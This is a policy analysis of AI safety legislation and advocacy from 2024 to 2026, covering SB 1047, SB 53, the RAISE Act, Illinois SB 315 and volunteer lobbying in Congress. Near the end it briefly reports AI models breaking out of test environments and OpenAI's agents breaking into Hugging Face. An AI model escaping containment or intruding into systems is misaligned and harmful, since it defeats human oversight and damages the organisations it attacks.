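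Legislators notice how long these lines are. In 2025 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the chair of the Privacy Committee, congratulated Wiener on a shorter line of opponents than the year before. Ten volunteers at the June 2024 hearing would have more than tripled the line of supporters. The lines do not measure public opinion, however, because organizations send people to stand in them.

Encode, which sponsored the bill with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action, came closest to bringing ordinary young people to Sacramento. Its 19-year-old founder, Sneha Revanur, testified in April and June that a few companies were shaping the future her generation would inherit. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) records Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, telling the committee in July that people at Encode had received threats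 over the bill. Both spoke as leaders of a sponsoring organization, so their testimony does not show that Encode's student members came to Sacramento.

Wiener also discussed the bill with students at the University of San Francisco on April 5, 2024. According to the university, its debate director invited him, and five students spoke. Students testified in Sacramento on other technology bills. At the June hearing, an undergraduate from UC Merced supported a bill to protect the earnings of children who appear in their parents' online videos. The Transparency Coalition's *Big Tuesday in Sacramento* (2025) describes a high school student testifying on a deepfake bill at hearings in April 2025. The committees were therefore open to young people without professional credentials, and supporters of SB 1047 could have made more use of this.

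### The case against SB 1047

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) argued that the bill made developers responsible for what others did with their models. Its representative at the July hearing, Laura Bennett, compared this to making an engine designer certify that nobody could build a dangerous car around the engine. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the data company Databricks, feared that developers would stop releasing open-source models in California, leaving everyone to use Chinese ones. In August, CalChamber (2024) publicized a statement by researchers who considered forecasts of AI risk unscientific.

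Wiener answered that anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer under ordinary law, which was much broader than his bill. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and took no position on the bill, said the safety tests took a few weeks and cost several million dollars at most. This makes the complaint about cost look weak for models that cost $100 million or more to train. The open-source objection was stronger. Wiener accepted part of it and amended the bill so that developers did not need the ability to shut down copies outside their possession.

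Some opponents had probably been discussing the bill in the building as well as speaking at hearings. Joe Patterson, a Republican on both Assembly committees, said in June that many people had stood outside his office the day before, trying to understand the new amendments. He did not identify them, but people studying a rewritten bill a day before its hearing were more likely lobbyists than volunteers. By July, people "from all over the world" had contacted him by email, text message and Facebook. A visit from a constituent would have stood out more.

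### The August appropriations hearing

SB 1047 next needed approval from the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills would cost the state. California's appropriations committees put many bills into a "suspense file" and decide them together in one quick hearing, so visitors have to make their case before it. In 2024 the decisions were due on August 15. KQED, a public broadcaster, reported that SB 1047 had provoked more industry opposition than any of six other AI bills then before the Senate's appropriations committee.

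Supporters responded with a phone and email campaign. In an online appeal, they asked Californians to write to the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, and vice-chair, Kate Sanchez, and to call their offices on August 13 or 14. They estimated that this would take five minutes in total. One caller, who lived in Wicks's area but could not vote, thought they had explained the bill poorly. The person who answered recorded the caller as a supporter but showed no sign of having understood the explanation.

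People who know the committee have an advantage at this stage. Pluribus News reported that Senate Appropriations lowered the fines and raised the legal threshold in a bill to fine social media companies for harming children, and that the changes closely matched Meta's recommendations. Its author, Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, said opponents had deliberately targeted the appropriations process. He withdrew the bill because he thought the changes had defeated its purpose.

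The committee approved SB 1047 with amendments that removed criminal penalties for perjury but left most of the safety requirements in place. CalChamber had objected in July to making developers certify their models under threat of those penalties. Supporters had asked the committee not to weaken the bill at all.

The full Assembly passed the bill on August 28, according to *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* (Ghaffary, 2024). The Assembly voted 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9, according to Astral Codex Ten, so winning over a few more legislators would not have changed the result in either chamber.

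### Newsom's veto

Whether the bill became law now depended on Governor Gavin Newsom. Wiener had told the Judiciary Committee that the legislature had not overridden a veto in almost half a century. Supporters therefore turned from legislators to the governor's office, where ordinary volunteers were less likely to get an appointment.

The campaign page *Join the SB 1047 coalition* suggested five actions for individuals, none of them a visit: posting on Twitter, calling Governor Newsom, signing a petition, sending a message through his website and writing a letter. It supplied wording for the calls and messages, but asked people to write their own letters and mention where they lived. Economic Security California Action announced in *SB 1047 Takes Flight!* (2024) that an airplane had circled the Capitol from 4 to 7 pm on September 9, towing a banner that urged Newsom to sign the bill.

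Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, counted more than 4,000 calls and more than 7,000 petition signatures in support of it (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). Some people are probably included in both figures, since the campaign page encouraged them to call and sign.

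Opponents of SB 1047 included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Representative Nancy Pelosi. Astral Codex Ten attributes Newsom's veto mainly to wealthy investors with political connections. It names Ron Conway, who had donated $200,000 to Newsom's campaign against a recall and had apparently lobbied against the bill. But the blog relied on anonymous supporters of the bill and had no direct evidence of why Newsom vetoed it.

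Newsom himself said that covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The blog called this explanation insincere, since critics had mostly complained that the bill would burden small developers. Newsom may not have been candid, but his point has some merit, because the cost of training a model is only a rough guide to the harm it can do.

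### SB 53 and a friendlier governor

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend a policy. The group included one of the bill's most vocal opponents and delivered its final report in June 2025. Wiener then added several of its recommendations to SB 53, which until then had only protected whistleblowers and created CalCompute. He said the new bill was about transparency, whereas SB 1047 had been about safety testing and liability.

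CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) records the version of the bill that the committee considered on July 16. It covered developers that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had at least $100 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with trade secrets removed, and report serious incidents, such as losing control of a model, within 24 hours. The attorney general could penalize companies that broke these rules, but the bill created no new liability for harm.

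One of the two main witnesses in favor was Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who had helped create what became Google Docs. He testified in a personal capacity and told the committee that he had never seen a technology its own builders understood so poorly. Of the supporters at these three hearings, Newman came closest to being a volunteer, but he was also president of an AI institute, and Wiener introduced him as an expert, a role few constituents could have filled.

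CalChamber and TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed the bill unless it was amended. They argued that a developer's size was a poor guide to risk, and that detailed disclosures could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. CalChamber also objected to requiring outside audits, because it thought nobody understood the technology better than its developers. The worry about attackers was reasonable, but the argument about audits was weaker, because even an expert developer has an interest in passing its own inspection.

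Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who had not voted for SB 1047, supported SB 53 in committee but told Wiener to settle his differences with the opponents and make sure the governor could accept the result. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and the sponsors of New York's bill welcomed it the same day (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*, 2025). The final law did not require audits. Wiener had negotiated with companies and the governor's staff throughout, and there is no sign that volunteers took part.

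### The RAISE Act in Albany

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. The public radio station WRVO (2025) reported that it was one of hundreds that lawmakers approved in the last days of their session. In *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) compared the bill's safety plans to seatbelts and airbags.

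The Act was stricter than SB 53 in several ways, as Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* explained that October. It covered any developer that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, even one with no revenue. Developers had to publish detailed safety policies that, if followed, would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm, and they could not release a model if their own tests showed that it posed an unreasonable risk. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

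The one known public event in Albany for the bill was a news conference. New York State Senate's *Senator Kristen Gonzalez's 2025 AI Week Programming* (2025) lists one for May 20 on the Capitol's Million Dollar Staircase, where Gonzalez, chair of the Senate's technology committee, would appear with colleagues and advocates. Pluribus News reported that the bills they promoted included one to stop powerful models from causing catastrophic harm. The event may have attracted publicity, but advocates at a news conference stand with legislators who already agree with them, while on a lobby day they can meet undecided ones.

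Technology companies held a lobby day in Albany that month. The trade group Tech:NYC brought 24 member companies, from startups to Amazon, to 34 meetings with legislators and their staff. It called this its largest lobby day so far and held another in 2026. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group's *SVLG Convenes Sacramento Lawmakers and Industry Leaders During Sacramento Advocacy Day* describes a similar annual event in California, focused on AI policy. Neither group reported that its members discussed a frontier AI bill, though the Leadership Group had opposed SB 1047 in committee. The groups' repeated lobby days show that companies consider them worthwhile.

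Opponents of RAISE also wrote to legislators. Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) describes a memo from the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and venture capital firms including Andreessen Horowitz. In the memo, the network supported regulating truly high-risk uses of AI but argued that RAISE and similar bills went much further. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter to legislative leaders, warned of unworkable burdens on developers. The AI Alliance argued that the bill would effectively stop companies from releasing frontier open-source models in New York, because developers could not control what others did with them.

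The American Innovators Network, a coalition, warned on its campaign page *Stop the RAISE Act* that the bill and two others could force early-stage startups to close. The warning was misleading about RAISE, since hardly any early-stage startup spends $100 million on training. The AI Alliance had a better argument, because many small companies build on open-source models that larger ones release.

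### Six months on the governor's desk

In New York, a bill can wait for months after the legislature passes it because, by custom, the legislature does not send it to the governor until the governor asks for it. The ten-day deadline for signing begins only once the bill is sent. Bores told Tech Brew (2025) that New York also has an unusual process, called chapter amendments, that lets the governor negotiate changes to a bill after it passes.

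Governor Kathy Hochul therefore had from June to December to seek changes, the longest opportunity for visits on any of the four bills. Volunteers could have asked their own legislators to resist weaker terms, since the legislature also has to pass the amendments, but none is known to have done so in person.

While RAISE awaited Governor Hochul's decision, its industry opponents paid for the kind of public pressure that AI safety groups usually ask volunteers to provide. Pluribus News' *Lobbying push reheats as AI bill heads to Hochul* likened the fight to the previous year's in California. By October, Transformer found, the American Innovators Network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 for the year. One contract included petitions, community outreach and recruiting local people to "champion responsible AI". The network had also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising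 against RAISE and other bills. Some of its Facebook ads gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor.

Companies had other ways of influencing the bill. Bores showed drafts to the leading AI developers before introducing it, and some gave detailed comments. He complained that certain California venture capital firms declined to suggest specific changes and then spent heavily to defeat the bill. In November, Leading the Future, a $100 million political fund backed by AI companies and investors, announced that Bores's campaign for Congress would be its first target. That threat could discourage other legislators from sponsoring similar bills.

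Tech Oversight Project (2025) published a letter from New York parents, dated December 12, urging Governor Hochul to sign RAISE as the legislature had passed it. Some of the parents had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media. Their stories could move her, but the bill mainly addressed much larger disasters. The same month, an online post encouraged people worried about catastrophic risk to call Hochul's office. Neither the letter nor the post describes a visit.

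Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating substantial changes. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, found the differences between the final Act and SB 53 minor but meaningful. Transformer had warned in October that industry might persuade Hochul to remove the provisions that went beyond California's law, and this seems mostly to have happened. Supporters still got a second large state to regulate frontier developers. In January, City & State's *State lawmakers are ready to try regulating the AI industry again* (2026) noted that earlier New York AI bills had also been weakened.

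### AI Week in May 2026

The next year, more advocates came to Albany, but for other causes. *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymembers Steve Otis and Michaelle Solages* (New York State Senate, 2026), the hosts' press release, describes four days of events that May.

On May 12 Gonzalez introduced Maria Raine to the Senate. Raine's son Adam had died by suicide after using ChatGPT, which Gonzalez said had helped him do so. Raine then met with legislators alongside Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and the National Association of Social Workers. They asked for two bills, one to keep young people from using chatbots with unsafe features and another to ban chatbots from providing mental health care. The social workers were holding their own advocacy day at the time, so the meetings closely resembled a lobby day, though the release does not give the number of unpaid visitors.

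The next day more than 100 advocates rallied on the Million Dollar Staircase for a three-year halt to new data center permits, citing electricity prices, water use, noise and pollution. The environmental group Food & Water Watch took part, and its state director called the event a lobby day. A halt in one state might slow AI development slightly, but companies could build elsewhere.

The release names no group that came for frontier safety, and none of the nine bills it lists is about frontier AI. The closest in name, the New York AI Act, concerns the use of AI in important decisions about people's lives. Frontier safety was absent partly because RAISE was already law. Legislators' interests had also changed. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) describes a shift in that session from regulating AI developers to regulating particular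 uses, and Bores was now a sponsor of the bill on chatbots and young people.

AI Week nonetheless shows that a volunteer lobby day on frontier AI would have been practical in Albany. A sympathetic senator organized the program, and the other groups had bills ready to discuss. They also had people who could speak about harm they had already suffered, and such speakers are harder to find when the concern is a future catastrophe.

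### Illinois SB 315

Illinois followed with SB 315, which uses much the same definitions and thresholds as the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's law-firm summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also adds stronger protection for whistleblowers and prevents local governments from making their own AI rules. Most importantly, it requires developers to have independent audits, which are annual according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. California's lawmakers had considered audits for SB 53 the year before, over CalChamber's objections.

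SB 315's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, presented it in committee on May 13, 2026, according to Capitol Wolf. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House then passed it unanimously. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, as JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reported.

Part of the industry supported the bill this time. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, endorsed SB 315 and noted that the three states' laws were becoming a national framework in practice. Companies that expect regulation have good reason to prefer a single national standard to different rules in each state, and CNHI, a newspaper company, reported that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to work toward one.

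Encode says it helped pass SB 315, but there is no known visit to Springfield by its students or other volunteers. A lobby day would have been difficult to arrange after the committee hearing, because the Senate voted only eight days later. A national group would have had to start planning before the hearing, though people who already knew their state senator could have called or visited in that time.

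## What the groups say the visits achieved

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI comparable to those in California, New York and Illinois, but the groups say their visits achieved smaller results. Many of their figures count what the groups did, such as holding meetings, rather than what legislators did afterwards, such as changing a bill. The table leaves out counts of meetings and lists what the groups and their participants say came of the meetings in Washington.

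| Claimed result | Who did the work | Claimed by | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three offices accepted edits to their bills | CAIP's employees | Green-Lowe | No, the offices are unnamed |
| Three sponsors quoted CAIP in press releases | CAIP's employees | Green-Lowe | Yes, but not whether it mattered |
| A letter by Representative Tom Kean Jr. echoed CAIP's survey | CAIP's employees | Green-Lowe | Partly, by comparing the texts |
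| Offices invited proposals for spending and defense bills | CAIP's employees | Green-Lowe | No |
| Congress adopted a policy on AI in nuclear weapons systems | A coalition led by Encode | Encode | The policy, but not Encode's influence |
| A meeting produced leads on at least two more offices | PauseCon's volunteers | The New Jersey attendee | No |
| An office came round after weeks of follow-up | A local PauseAI organizer | The New Jersey attendee | No, the office is unnamed |

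Every result that an outsider could even partly check came from an organization's professional work. The only evidence for the two results credited to volunteers is one attendee's secondhand account.

### CAIP's edits, endorsements and letter

The accepted edits are the most impressive item on the list. According to Green-Lowe, they would have given a safety office more power, kept safety officials financially independent, or assigned new duties to an agency able to carry them out. Details like these can decide whether a law works, and a constituent with half an hour would be unlikely to raise them. But none of the bills passed before that Congress ended in January 2025, so the edits improved only drafts. Green-Lowe fairly blames a historically unproductive session.

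CAIP's endorsements are easier to verify. The House science committee linked to several of them. CAIP was also the only organization listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill on checking customers who order synthetic DNA. Green-Lowe was proud of this but appalled that nobody else had endorsed the bill. The listing shows that an office was happy to use CAIP's name, but also that the bill had very little organized support.

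The Kean letter has a weaker connection to lobbying. CAIP surveyed congressional candidates and endorsed two who pledged to promote AI safety, including Kean, a New Jersey Republican. Kean later wrote to the heads of AI companies to ask how they were following up on their voluntary security commitments. Green-Lowe says the letter echoed some of the survey's language. The survey was a campaign questionnaire, so even if Kean's staff borrowed its wording, the letter is not evidence that the visits had an effect. The voluntary commitments were also a common subject at the time, and two people writing about them could easily choose similar words.

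CAIP submitted 15 proposals for the spending and defense bills but closed before Congress finished either. There is no known account of what happened to the proposals.

Green-Lowe does not claim any legislative result from the students' demonstration day. By September 2026, Representative Bill Foster, who had toured the exhibits, was helping to lead a push for a House committee on AI. The exhibits may have encouraged him, but he was probably already interested in AI risk, since he gave the students half an hour.

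### PauseCon's leads and ControlAI's signatures

The New Jersey attendee described the PauseCon meetings as marginal progress, which seems about right. A lead on another office is useful only if someone follows it up, and no later account shows whether anyone did. In the story of the persistent organizer, it is also unclear whether the office that "got on board" supported a treaty or only finally agreed to meet.

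The lawmakers ControlAI can cite as public supporters of its campaign are British. lgonza and a co-author count 125 by May 5, 2026, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. About half of the politicians it met who did not already support the campaign signed its statement afterward. Two debates in the House of Lords followed, and in March 2026 the MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. As of May, the House of Commons had not considered the amendment.

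For the United States, the same analysis reports only briefings. The equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 offices in about nine months. ControlAI's American page likewise lists briefings and messages, but no supporting lawmakers or bills so far. The slow progress is understandable, since the American campaign is younger, has fewer employees, and reaches mostly staffers, who cannot sign a statement for their member.

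lgonza and the co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose all of this. The number of signatures should still be reliable, since a lawmaker whom ControlAI wrongly listed could object. Their conclusion that ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to spend money on preventing extinction deserves more suspicion.

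One of the groups' estimates is that more than 10,000 emails from ControlAI's British subscribers to politicians produced perhaps five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Meetings were far more effective, but employees held them, so the comparison does not show how well unpaid constituents would have done in those meetings.

### Cosponsors before and after PauseCon

PauseCon's volunteers asked for support for the Risk Evaluation Act and a statement on extinction, both of which would leave a public record. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists two cosponsors for the Act. Richard Blumenthal joined on the day it was introduced, and Marsha Blackburn joined on March 19, 2026, more than three weeks before the volunteers' first meetings. In June, Legisletter still showed cosponsors from only Connecticut and Tennessee, so no senator had joined in the roughly two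 months after PauseCon. Blackburn was the only one of the Commerce Committee's 28 members to have cosponsored the Act, although the volunteers had a special request for that committee.

Some senators were willing to support an AI bill from Hawley. By December 2025, his GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, had 11 cosponsors, seven of whom he announced in *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025). A bill about children and chatbots is much easier to support than one that makes companies hand over their models to the government.

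The Act is a rather harsh test of PauseCon, however, because it was the volunteers' third request, and of the five members whose offices the New Jersey attendee visited, only Senators Booker and Kim could cosponsor a Senate bill. Neither had done so by June. None of the five is known to have made a public statement on extinction risk since the visits, either. PauseCon reached many more offices, but without a list, nobody outside PauseAI US can check the rest.

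### Three bills at the end of 2026

By December, Congress had stronger proposals to consider than the Risk Evaluation Act. The table compares the three that Hashim and colleagues take most seriously. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
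| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Stage in early December | Revised in November | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule for releasing a model | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval required | Must meet government safety standards |

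The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect other people. The government could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of AI development, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but the Act's main weakness is that most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

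Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, first proposed the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), that version would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's revision instead made the standards a minimum that states could exceed and added a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, but he sponsored mandatory audits two years after calling licensing frontier AI the wrong path in 2024.

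None of the three bills contains the treaty that PauseCon's volunteers wanted. The limits on capability growth in the SAFE AI Act come closest to a pause. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence is closer still to what ControlAI and the volunteers ask for. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported on that bill in September.

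The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts also resemble CAIP's model bill, which combined private audits with a government office that could block a release. CAIP had closed a year earlier, however, and a simpler explanation than its influence is that congressional offices found the idea elsewhere. Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI systems, has been making a similar case, and its chief executive praises the FRONTIER Act in a press release carried by Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional announcements. California also enacted a law on "independent verification organizations" in 2026.

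The bills could also easily fail. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### What the sponsors say moved them

No sponsor of these bills is known to have credited a visit from constituents. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, Jacobs points to models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies, and says Americans are rightly concerned. Beyer cites recent incidents and warnings from experts. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff describes four years of learning from experts, companies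 and researchers, many of them in California. Some of them were presumably Schiff's constituents, but he valued them for their knowledge.

Foster came closest to crediting ordinary voters. Explaining his support for a House committee on AI, he said that AI was consistently one of the top issues when he talked to voters at home (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). He was not describing a lobby day, and the voters may have been more worried about jobs or electricity bills than extinction.

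Sponsors' failure to mention the visits is only weak evidence that the visits had no effect. A press release about a hacking incident is more persuasive than one about a meeting with volunteers, so a sponsor would cite the incident even if both had mattered. But sponsors had many other reasons to act in 2026, some much more dramatic than a lobby day.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, with its unprecedented hacking abilities, in April, the same month as PauseCon. Comparing Congress before and after that month therefore measures the combined effect of Mythos and about sixty volunteers.

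Then, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On July 23 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Lieu's office. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, presented the bill as a response to the break-in. Lieu also had his own reasons, having signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI began its campaign in late 2024.

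The pressure increased after that. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to support efforts to pace AI development. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning about extinction. LaCasse reported that, according to people familiar with talks between Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the resignation largely motivated the senators' work on a safety bill. OpenAI emailed congressional offices that month urging them to act. By October, Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill, which Hashim considered weaker than the FRONTIER Act (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026). A poll that Transformer published around the beginning of December found that voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown.

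### Would counting cosponsors settle it?

If PauseAI US published its list of visited offices, and a bill had matching versions in both chambers, an outsider could compare cosponsorship rates between the offices that volunteers visited and the rest. As an invented example, suppose volunteers visit 60 of the 535 offices, and 6 of those members (10%) later cosponsor the bill, compared with about 24 of the other 475 (5%).

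This looks like a success, but six is a small number. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between the two rates would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 60 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 475) = √(0.0015 + 0.0001) = 0.04,

or 4 percentage points. The gap is 5 points, only slightly more than one standard error. Researchers usually want a gap of about two before they rule out chance. With these numbers, nine visited members would have to cosponsor instead of six.

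Even a larger gap between visited and unvisited offices would not show that the visits caused it. Groups choose whom to visit, and offices that already care about AI accept meetings more readily. At a constituent lobby day, the choice also depends on where volunteers live, and a district with an active PauseAI group may have many other worried voters. These factors would probably make visits look more effective than they are. A campaign that concentrated on undecided or hostile members could make visits look less effective than they are.

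Choosing the offices at random would remove this bias, but Congress has too few offices for a clear result. An experiment would need about 430 offices in each group, or 860 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%. Congress has only 535 voting members. State legislatures have many more members in total, which is one reason the experiments with calls and emails took place there.

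A staffer's explanation of what changed the member's mind would be more direct evidence, as would a public statement that used the volunteers' wording soon after a meeting. Before a lobby day, a group could also list the members it expected to act without a visit. These methods don't require hundreds of offices, but someone would have to keep records and publish the disappointing ones.

### What the work cost

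CAIP is the only one of these groups whose costs are public in any detail. Green-Lowe put its minimum budget at about $1.6 million a year for a team of ten, more than 90% of it for salaries and health insurance. Two of the ten were lobbyists, who covered all 535 members and about 250 committees and subcommittees. Green-Lowe argued that the lobbyists needed policy experts, organizers and a communications director, because offices asked whom CAIP represented and whom it had consulted about its bill.

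At that rate, one position cost about $160,000 a year. CAIP averaged six positions over slightly less than two years, which suggests it spent roughly $1.8 million in total, or $4,500 for each of its 406 meetings. The second figure overstates the cost of a meeting, since the same money paid for CAIP's other work. CAIP's total spending was small compared with the industry's: Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, by Green-Lowe's account.

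When Green-Lowe appealed for donations in May 2025, CAIP had about $150,000 left, enough to last until the end of the month. The year before, several donors had written six-figure checks after half an hour on Zoom. In 2025, eight funders and individual donors turned CAIP down. According to Green-Lowe, none offered a specific criticism. Some thought other projects were more promising or doubted that politics was still a good way to make AI safer, and others had heard from third parties that CAIP was a poor choice.

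The appeal failed, and CAIP soon announced that it was closing. The donors' refusals give some indication of how outsiders judged its claimed results, but they are hard to interpret. One reader of the appeal suspected that donors feared hostile press coverage of their political work. Another suggested that some donors had ties to AI companies, but was not very confident that this mattered. CAIP had also hired too quickly, and some employees ended up in jobs that did not suit them. An organization can do useful work and still be a poor choice for donors, so CAIP's closure does not prove that the meetings achieved nothing.

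No figure for PauseCon's cost was found, but the time spent can be roughly compared. Sixty volunteers at a four-day conference spend a total of 240 days on it, not counting the organizers' preparation. ControlAI's 1.2 American employees worked for about 230 days in nine months and reached more than 90 offices, probably more than PauseCon did. A trained employee therefore seems at least as efficient as a lobby day at reaching many offices. The volunteers' advantages are that they are unpaid and that most can visit as constituents.

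### The case for visiting anyway

Green-Lowe cited recent history to argue for being ready before a disaster. The attacks of September 11, 2001 led to the PATRIOT Act, and the 2008 financial crisis led to the Dodd-Frank Act, though each law had seemed unthinkable or implausible beforehand. On this view, a meeting that produces nothing in April can still be useful in a crisis, when a staffer needs advice quickly and remembers whom to call.

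The summer of 2026 partly tested the argument for preparation. The Hugging Face break-in was the kind of warning Green-Lowe had described, and Congress responded with bills. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had a detailed text ready that same month, so they had probably written much of it beforehand. This supports the argument, as does Blair's longer meeting with a House office after the break-in. But CAIP, which had built its whole strategy around such a moment, had closed about a year earlier, and relationships with staffers are valuable only while both sides stay in their jobs.

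Visits also train volunteers, who will find their second meeting easier than their first and may recruit others. Green-Lowe expected this to be slow, because new supporters usually need several months before they can persuade anyone else, and a national campaign needs many thousands of them. Volunteers can also help professional lobbyists, who can point to a group of voters from the member's own district when an office asks which part of the public their organization represents.

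A British climate campaign gives some idea of the scale this might take. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, three and a half years after the campaign launched. lgonza and the co-author consider it the gold standard of British advocacy. The example is encouraging for anyone who believes in pressure from constituents, but the campaign had more than 3,000 times as many participants as PauseCon had volunteers with meetings, and most people already accepted that climate change was real.

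### The case against

Volunteers could have spent the days they used for visits on other work, such as recruiting in a powerful committee chair's district or working on a state bill that was close to passing. This tradeoff is easy to overlook when staffers are friendly, because a polite meeting feels like progress even when the office does nothing afterwards. A group that counts meetings will also tend to hold more of them, whether or not they work.

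The events of 2026 also suggest that Congress can become alarmed about AI without much help from volunteers. If members are persuaded mostly by incidents, resignations and company executives, the scarce skill is writing a good bill and defending it against industry lobbyists, which is mostly work for professionals. Constituents might still matter at that stage by giving a nervous member a reason to vote yes. That would be a reason to save the largest lobby days for when a bill is close to a vote, although a group that waits until then will bring volunteers who have never lobbied before.

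A modest lobby day seems worth holding on these grounds, mainly to train volunteers and find sympathetic offices. The argument is weaker for spending a lot of money on one, or for repeating it every year without checking what the visited members did next. PauseAI US could do much of that checking with little effort, since it knows which offices its volunteers visited, and members' cosponsorships and statements are public.
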